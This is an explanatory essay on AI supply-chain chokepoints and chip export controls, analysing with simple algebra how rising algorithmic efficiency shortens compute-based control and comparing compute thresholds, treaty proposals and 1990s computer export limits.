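# Chokepoints in AI development and how long they last as algorithms become more efficient

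## What a chokepoint is and how rising efficiency weakens it

A chokepoint in AI development is an input or service that developers need and that so few suppliers provide that a government can restrict who gets it. Specialised chips are the best-known case. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and put strict controls on the advanced machinery and software for making them. The word had long described places such as the Strait of Hormuz before Farrell and Newman (2019) gave it its present economic sense in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argued that global networks of money, goods and information grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut its adversaries off from what flows through it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where specialisation leaves small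 groups of organisations in control of assets, resources or knowledge that others depend on.

AI differs from oil or banking in that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computing, so the scarce input becomes less necessary every year. Whether a chokepoint survives this depends on whether its holder wants to stay ahead of a rival or to keep certain actors from gaining one particular ability.

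### How developers build and run an AI system

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print chip patterns onto silicon. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which manufacturers need to make the best chips at scale. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Chipmakers use lithography to make processors, and packaging plants join these to fast memory to form AI chips. Operators then install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. "Compute" is the computing power these chips provide. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP).

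The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the rest of the work into stages. Developers collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the first and largest training run, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

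The result is a raw model with broad knowledge. Post-training turns it into a capable assistant, reasoner or agent. Developers give it worked examples, reward it for answers that people prefer, or reward it for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Post-training needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

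Developers evaluate the model between rounds of post-training and again before release to test what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, and one copy needs little hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it takes only a few. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, as do reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

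Six points on this chain could be controlled: lithography machines, chips, training data, post-training know-how, evaluation, and inference at large scale. Evaluation is included because a law or a large customer could make release depend on tests that only a few organisations know how to run. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can bypass most of the chain, because they can run and change this open-weight model without the chips, data or know-how used to train it. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

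### Five tests of a chokepoint

An input works as a chokepoint to the extent that it has few suppliers, those suppliers can withhold it, outsiders can detect its use, buyers have no ready substitute, and better methods do not reduce the need for it.

The number of suppliers is the easiest of these to measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in the layers of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500; American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Layers closer to the physical inputs are much more concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier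 models about 1,150.

The index counts firms, but a government cares more about how many of those firms fall under its own law. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, instead looks at the market share held by a single country or close alliance, and finds that true chokepoints typically involve a share near 90 percent. By his figures, Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. Four American companies together have over 70 percent of the market for cloud services, which is more control than the index suggests but still leaves customers with alternatives.

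*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the standard argument that chips are easier to detect, and to exclude people from using, than data or algorithms. Large clusters of AI chips fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes, so they are hard to hide. Chips are also rival goods, since capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Whoever holds a chip can also disconnect everyone else from it. Data and algorithms lack these properties, and once someone has published them, copying costs almost nothing. The American government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed for this reason. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, which the authorities need the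 owner's cooperation to learn.

A supplier with a large market share may still be replaceable. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China curbed exports, shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman calls this a false chokepoint and contrasts it with rare-earth metals, where a new mine typically takes nine years to reach production. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the difference depends on the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to qualify a new supplier, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity. Even when a rival AI chip is nominally available, switching to it may require rewriting software and retraining engineers. Fishman also warns that every use of a chokepoint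 gives other countries a reason to develop substitutes.

All of this would also apply to magnets or machine tools, but in AI the need for the restricted input shrinks as algorithms become more efficient. A carmaker cut off from rare-earth magnets needs about as many next year for the same number of motors, while an AI developer cut off from chips needs fewer next year for the same model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this shrinking need the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

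### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what the shrinking need does to developers of different sizes. Their model starts from money. An investment i buys a compute budget b, and how large a budget depends on hardware prices: b = f_h(i). Algorithms turn the budget into performance p, so p = f_a(b). Together,

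p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Algorithmic efficiency also rose, which means developers needed less compute to reach a given capability. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Together, the two improvements cut the cost by a factor of about four each year.

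As algorithms become more efficient, the curve of performance against investment shifts left and up. The leftward shift, called the access effect, means that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The upward shift, called the performance effect, means that each actor gets more from the same spending. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that learn from less data.

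Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller firm, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency rises, the large company becomes able to do so, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual, by which time both companies have gone well beyond X. If X is dangerous, society has only until others can reproduce it to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval the critical period and suggest that governments may sometimes want to lengthen it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

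### How long control over a fixed capability lasts

Denying a fixed capability means keeping a particular dangerous ability from certain actors entirely. Because of the access effect, restricting compute can do this only for a limited time, which we can calculate with simple algebra.

Suppose the capability first appears in a model whose training took 10²⁶ FLOP, while the restricted actor can get only 10²⁴. Call the ratio between the two G, here 100. The requirement falls each year by a factor a. This is catch-up efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. The actor's own compute meanwhile grows each year by a factor h. After t years the requirement is 10²⁶ / aᵗ and the actor has 10²⁴ × hᵗ. Control fails when the two meet, which happens when (a × h)ᵗ = G. Taking logarithms of both sides,

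years = ln G / (ln a + ln h)

With a = 3 and an actor whose compute does not grow (h = 1), this is 4.61 / 1.10, or 4.2 years. An actor with a steady budget who can buy new hardware freely does better. A doubling every two years is a factor of 1.4 a year, and with h = 1.4 control lasts 3.2 years. Year by year, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Years since the capability appeared | Compute needed | Actor with h = 1 | Actor with h = 1.4 |
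|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 5.4 |

Because the duration of control grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, widening the gap adds relatively little time. Increasing it tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, might take a great deal of policing and diplomacy, but at a = 3 and h = 1 it adds only 2.1 years. The value of a matters much more. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year, and at 60 the hundredfold gap lasts 1.1 years instead of 4.2. Permanent control would require a × h to be 1 or less. With a = 3, the restricted actor's compute would have to shrink by two-thirds every year. Ordinary export controls don't achieve this because they leave existing chips in place.

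Barnett expects governance through compute to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps rising, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. For a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train today, the formula with a = 3 and h = 1 puts that point roughly eight to eleven years away. This assumes a consumer card performs as well as a data-centre chip, which overstates the card's performance. Faster efficiency gains or better cards would bring that point closer.

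These figures apply to actors who train their own models, when rates are steady and compute is the only obstacle. Actors who also lack data or skilled engineers will take longer, while those who download published weights or steal unpublished ones don't have to wait at all.

### Why a lead does not run out on the same schedule

Holding a lead means keeping one's best systems ahead of a rival's. The formula above assumes a fixed target, but the leader's systems keep improving while the rival tries to catch up.

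If the leader has compute L, the rival has compute F, and better algorithms multiply what each gets from its compute by the same factor E, the ratio between them is (L × E) / (F × E), which is still L / F. In the earlier example, the actor with 10²⁴ FLOP can do after 4.2 years what used to take 10²⁶, so control over that capability has failed. But the leader, still using 10²⁶, can now do what would originally have taken 10²⁸, so the gap is still a hundredfold. To close it, the rival needs more compute relative to the leader. If the rival's compute doubled every year while the leader's stayed flat, the rival would catch up after 6.6 years, whatever the value of a.

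In practice, leaders' compute has kept growing. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s frontier training runs could use about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. With better algorithms included, it projected the equivalent of a millionfold increase. A rival with the same algorithms but no growth in compute would get only a thousandfold gain. After the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how much an efficient model could do, CNAS (2025) still argued that the country with the most compute would keep the advantage in training the most advanced systems, deploying them at scale and running experiments. The algebra supports this as long as both sides get the same efficiency gains.

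Algorithmic improvements may not reach all developers at the same time, because large developers often discover them first and have become reluctant to publish them. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy widens a lead, but a performance ceiling narrows it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved them since. If the tasks that matter between two states have similar ceilings, the state that is behind will eventually reach them too.

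It also matters whether a lead is measured as a ratio or in time. The rival in the example is 4.2 years behind. If a rose from 3 to 10, the rival would be only 2.0 years behind, although the leader would still have a hundred times the compute. A government that wants time to harden its networks before a rival acquires a certain cyber capability would lose about half of that time, while a government that expects its best systems to face the rival's best systems directly may lose little.

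Chip export controls aim mainly to preserve a lead over rivals. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said their purpose was to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Fishman). The controls can still serve that purpose long after a rival has reproduced any particular model. But a lead may offer little protection against a capability such as designing a pathogen, because an attacker needs only the old capability and the defender's better model may not help. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

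## The case that hardware stays the strongest point of control

Supporters of hardware control accept that algorithms will keep improving, but they argue that compute is still easier to restrict than any other input, and that better algorithms help the developers with the most compute most. If both claims are true, a government that controls chips can keep its own developers ahead for as long as extra compute keeps producing better models.

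### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues base the first claim on four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a handful of firms supply it.

Large clusters can be detected by their power use, unlike datasets or new training methods. In 2023 Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together need more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts that year, few enough for a regulator to list.

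Compute is excludable even for paying customers, because most developers rent their chips and a cloud company can cut off their access in the middle of a training run. An operator that discovers a hacker using its cluster can also shut them out, but it can't take back a dataset or algorithm that a hacker has copied.

It is quantifiable because anyone who knows the number and type of chips in a cluster can estimate the largest training run it could support. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 20,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, the total is

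20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is just under the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to notify the government. No similar calculation works for talent. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field.

Production of advanced chips is more concentrated than training data, which comes from all over the internet. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung had the rest. Newcomers can't enter quickly, since EUV lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

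Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

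Supporters of hardware controls don't want to rely on rules about how people use finished models, because nobody can find every machine that runs a copy, and thieves or foreign states would ignore the rules anyway. Few companies can make a frontier model, and controlling compute lets a government act before the model exists.

### Why better algorithms favour whoever has the most compute

Efficiency gains that are equal for all developers don't change the ratio between large and small budgets. Pilz and colleagues add that this ratio has tended to grow, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Most of that growth came from higher spending, and a minor part came from cheaper hardware.

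Reaching a new capability first can also bring an advantage out of proportion to the gap in performance. In trading or litigation, where models compete directly, a slightly better model may take most of the gains. Network effects and economies of scale can then keep the early leader ahead after others have matched its model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in an essay that developers will buy more hardware as algorithms become more efficient. Many commentators had concluded the opposite a few weeks earlier, in early 2025, after DeepSeek matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B using about a tenth of the training compute.

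The essay turns on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things, such as human labour, when AI gets cheaper. In the standard model with constant elasticity, if the price of AI falls by a factor k, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of

k^(σ − 1)

If better algorithms make AI three times cheaper, relative spending on AI triples when σ = 2, stays the same when σ = 1, and falls by about 42 percent when σ = 0.5. Better algorithms don't change the price of a chip, so higher spending on compute means more chips. Whether spending rises depends on whether σ is above one.

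Epoch AI gives two reasons to think it is above one. More efficient methods raise the return on very large training runs, and cheaper AI can replace other inputs to production, above all labour. The essay relies on AI's own record rather than on the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption, which Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had invoked. Efficiency usually reduces total use in modern energy markets, but spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving about threefold a year. This record shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth, because investors may have been responding mainly to what the models could do.

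The rebound would fail if the market became saturated. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and for decades the share of the American economy spent on computers rose as the cost fell, reaching about 1 percent in 2000. The share then declined, as people who had a computer and a phone had little use for another. If AI stalls at the level of a good chatbot that everyone already has, a method that halves the compute per answer will roughly halve the compute in use. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid saturation because it can take over paid work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase in hardware spending.

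The rebound in demand keeps chips scarce and the frontier moving, so a rival without chips stays behind. But the rebound does not raise the compute that a small group needs for a capability that already exists.

### How a laboratory with a tenth of the compute might catch up

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers that spend far less on compute can catch up by using more efficient methods. A method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

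Companies with less compute could invent better algorithms faster. Having little compute gives them more reason to take risks on methods that save it, and they lose less when an experiment fails than a company whose training runs are many times larger. The author still thinks the leaders have the advantage. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), save a larger share of compute at larger scale. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI, neither of which was short of compute, came up with the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

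Copying the leaders' inventions is cheaper than developing new ones. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a company that copies still has to work out which details matter and then train a model, which might take another three months while the leader keeps advancing. The leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their work.

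The author takes the third option, distillation, most seriously. It may cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill such as mathematics. The author doubts that it can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Like copying, it mainly helps a laboratory follow the leaders, and the laboratory would need original inventions to overtake them.

The essay concludes that compute-poor laboratories probably can't compete at the frontier, though the author calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Chinese laboratories also may not stay compute-poor. The author thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens after that.

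### Who argues for chip controls in 2026

Anthropic has made the case most insistently. Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that strong models increasingly help to design their successors, so a lead in compute should compound. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that China has stayed close to the frontier through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, and that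 closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call in a statement published by the company. He opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and wants a crackdown on smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. He argues that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States because its own chip production is too small.

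Congress is also considering tighter controls on hardware. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that senators had put three bills into a package for the annual defence act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for chip exports to adversaries, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass support them. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove all three, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic left the council over the request.

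Anthropic has a financial interest in chip controls because they hold back Chinese developers, who sell capable models at lower prices. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which he opposes, would shield American companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Chip controls have some of the same effect. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times alleged a commercial motive in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Opponents of the controls have interests too, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the chips. Several of Sastry's coauthors worked at OpenAI, whose trade group now opposes the bills. The motives on both sides are a reason to check the figures, but little more than that.

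### How much time a lead in compute buys

Supporters of hardware controls promise a lead and time to prepare, but not that a capability will stay out of reach. The formula for a fixed capability, ln G / (ln a + ln h), gives a rough estimate of that lead. If the compute needed falls threefold a year (a = 3) and everyone's training compute grows fourfold a year (h = 4, a doubling every six months), a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute (G = 10) reaches each level about 11 months later. If distillation cuts the compute that laboratory needs to a third, the delay shrinks to about 6 months.

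These results are close to Anthropic's own estimates. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months in July, and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. The hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would require a wider gap in computing power. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American developers only Nvidia's, the production figures would imply a 25-fold gap for 2026 and a 50-fold gap for 2027, or delays of about 16 and 19 months. This makes the crude assumption that training runs grow in proportion to national chip supply, and faster efficiency gains would shorten all these delays.

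Whether gaining a year or so is worthwhile depends on when that year comes. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, calls this two-year window an unfounded assumption and notes that Amodei had published a version of the same two scenarios in January 2025. By September 2026 he was writing of "the next 3-5 years".

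Supporters of hardware controls concede more about small groups than about China. Sastry and colleagues write that training is becoming easier to spread across several smaller sites, which makes it harder to detect. They also point to specialised models that never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2 surpassed people at predicting protein structures with under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and Pilz want governments to act early on capabilities for which no good defence exists. Amodei says that chip controls help only indirectly against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to address those threats.

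### The facts on which the case depends

The argument for hardware control holds only if these claims about the world are true:

- Larger training runs keep producing better models at the tasks that matter, with no ceiling close enough for followers to reach soon.
- Copying and distillation save compute-poor laboratories less than the gap they have to cover, which is now roughly tenfold.
- China can't make enough advanced chips of its own for several years, and governments can stop most smuggling and remote rental.
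- Frontier training still needs large, visible data centres, even as developers learn to split a run across many sites.
- The worst dangers come from large general models, and not from small specialised ones.
- Leading developers neither publish the weights of their most capable models nor lose them to thieves.

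## The case that rising efficiency defeats hardware control

Critics of hardware control mostly accept that chips are easy to find and count. They doubt that counting chips will control dangerous AI when developers need fewer of them each year, but they disagree about what to do instead. Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, wants governments to rely much less on compute as a measure of risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want far tighter limits on compute, and limits on research as well. Others, including the chipmaker Nvidia, think rivals respond to chip bans by learning to manage without the banned chips.

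### Compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run becomes subject to legal duties or limits. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that their model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can inspect models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover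 or €15 million.

The American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lapsed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that set it. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models it covers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked federal order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches duties to inference.

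### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She mainly objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also pointed out that no model in use at the time met the criteria in the US executive order, so the order addressed expected harms from future models rather than harms from existing ones.

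Leading developers have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but her main objection has become stronger. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, three years later a developer can match a late-2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using less than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. Ansari lists four methods, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on inference. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so counting it barely changes the total. To illustrate the inference method, Ansari describes a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model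 answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. However, Barnett notes that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the number doesn't have to measure danger exactly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and argues that there must be a mechanism for updating it. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run starts and verify it afterwards. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that cost millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators can use both.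 They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms.

The reply is convincing for rules that require a report or a test, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do little more than paperwork. It is less convincing for small, efficient models that the filter misses, because the Commission can designate these individually only after it learns about them.

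The threshold is also hard to revise, because regulators would have to lower it to keep up with better algorithms but raise it to keep the list of regulated models short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and a review was among its priorities for 2026. But in April it had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and Ansari still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in September.

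### MIRI's falling limits and research bans

MIRI's proposal would use compute limits to stop dangerous training runs altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an example treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it could be done safely. Its main limits are:

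| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from inspectors |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. The team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. So they chose a level at which they expected models built with 2025 methods to be safe, with a margin for better algorithms.

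The stricter limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they could prevent large modifications. The lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, would take 16 H100s about a week to reach, which is more than a hobbyist would do by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

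Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and other proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. The four that specify thresholds begin their prohibitions at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would take 6.3 years to improve by a factor of a thousand, the width of that range.

The treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. Lowering the limits works only temporarily. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues point out, the size of the clusters that inspectors have to monitor also falls threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it drops below a single chip within three years, and eventually inspectors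 would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary improvement.

For these reasons the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Barnett, who coauthored the treaty, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

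The research bans look like the hardest part to enforce. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and proposes to check on them through interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. It cites as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, while a better training method works on chips that people already own. Another precedent, the American restrictions on cryptography that lasted until 1996, is discouraging because the attempt to hold back the RSA algorithm failed. Barnett also concedes that bans on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate the research.

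### Whether chip bans teach rivals to do without

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. The usual evidence is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers designed their software around those slow connections, and V3 rivalled Llama 3 405B. Huawei is the other example, because the controls removed its strongest competitor from much of the Chinese market, though Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

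We can't tell from this evidence how far the same companies would have got with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. V3 owes much of its efficiency to a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Google researchers had applied it to large language models years earlier, with no shortage of chips. In 2014, eight years before the controls, China set up a national fund to build its own chip industry. Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its methods, but the company may still have advanced more slowly than it would have with better hardware.

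A rough calculation shows how much scarcity would have to help. Suppose that controls cut a company's compute by a factor c, and that the shortage raises its yearly efficiency gain from a to a′. After t years, the company is better off than it would have been without controls only if

(a′ / a)ᵗ > c

If chip controls cut a company's computing power tenfold, and scarcity raises its yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold, the extra gain takes eight years to make up for the cut. Even then, the company gains on its rivals only if they don't copy its methods, and DeepSeek, for example, publishes many of its own. So unless scarcity greatly speeds up research, better algorithms are a weak reason to think that chip controls shorten the rivals' lead.

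Algorithmic gains are a stronger reason to worry about small actors than about the American lead, because small actors can use the published methods too. If the fourfold rate applied to everyone, a hundredfold compute gap would keep a fixed capability out of their reach for 3.3 years instead of 4.2. A rival's domestic chips are also a more serious problem for the lead than algorithms, because a new chip industry raises the rival's compute directly and American companies can't cancel that advantage by copying it.

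### The computer export limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict computing power before. During the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials worried that buyers would use them for nuclear weapons design and other military work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the history of the limits. From 1996 onward, the figures below apply to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

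| Decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular type of 32-processor server would reach 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules they would have needed a licence for sale to a Chinese military buyer. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a cluster, and a congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing so.

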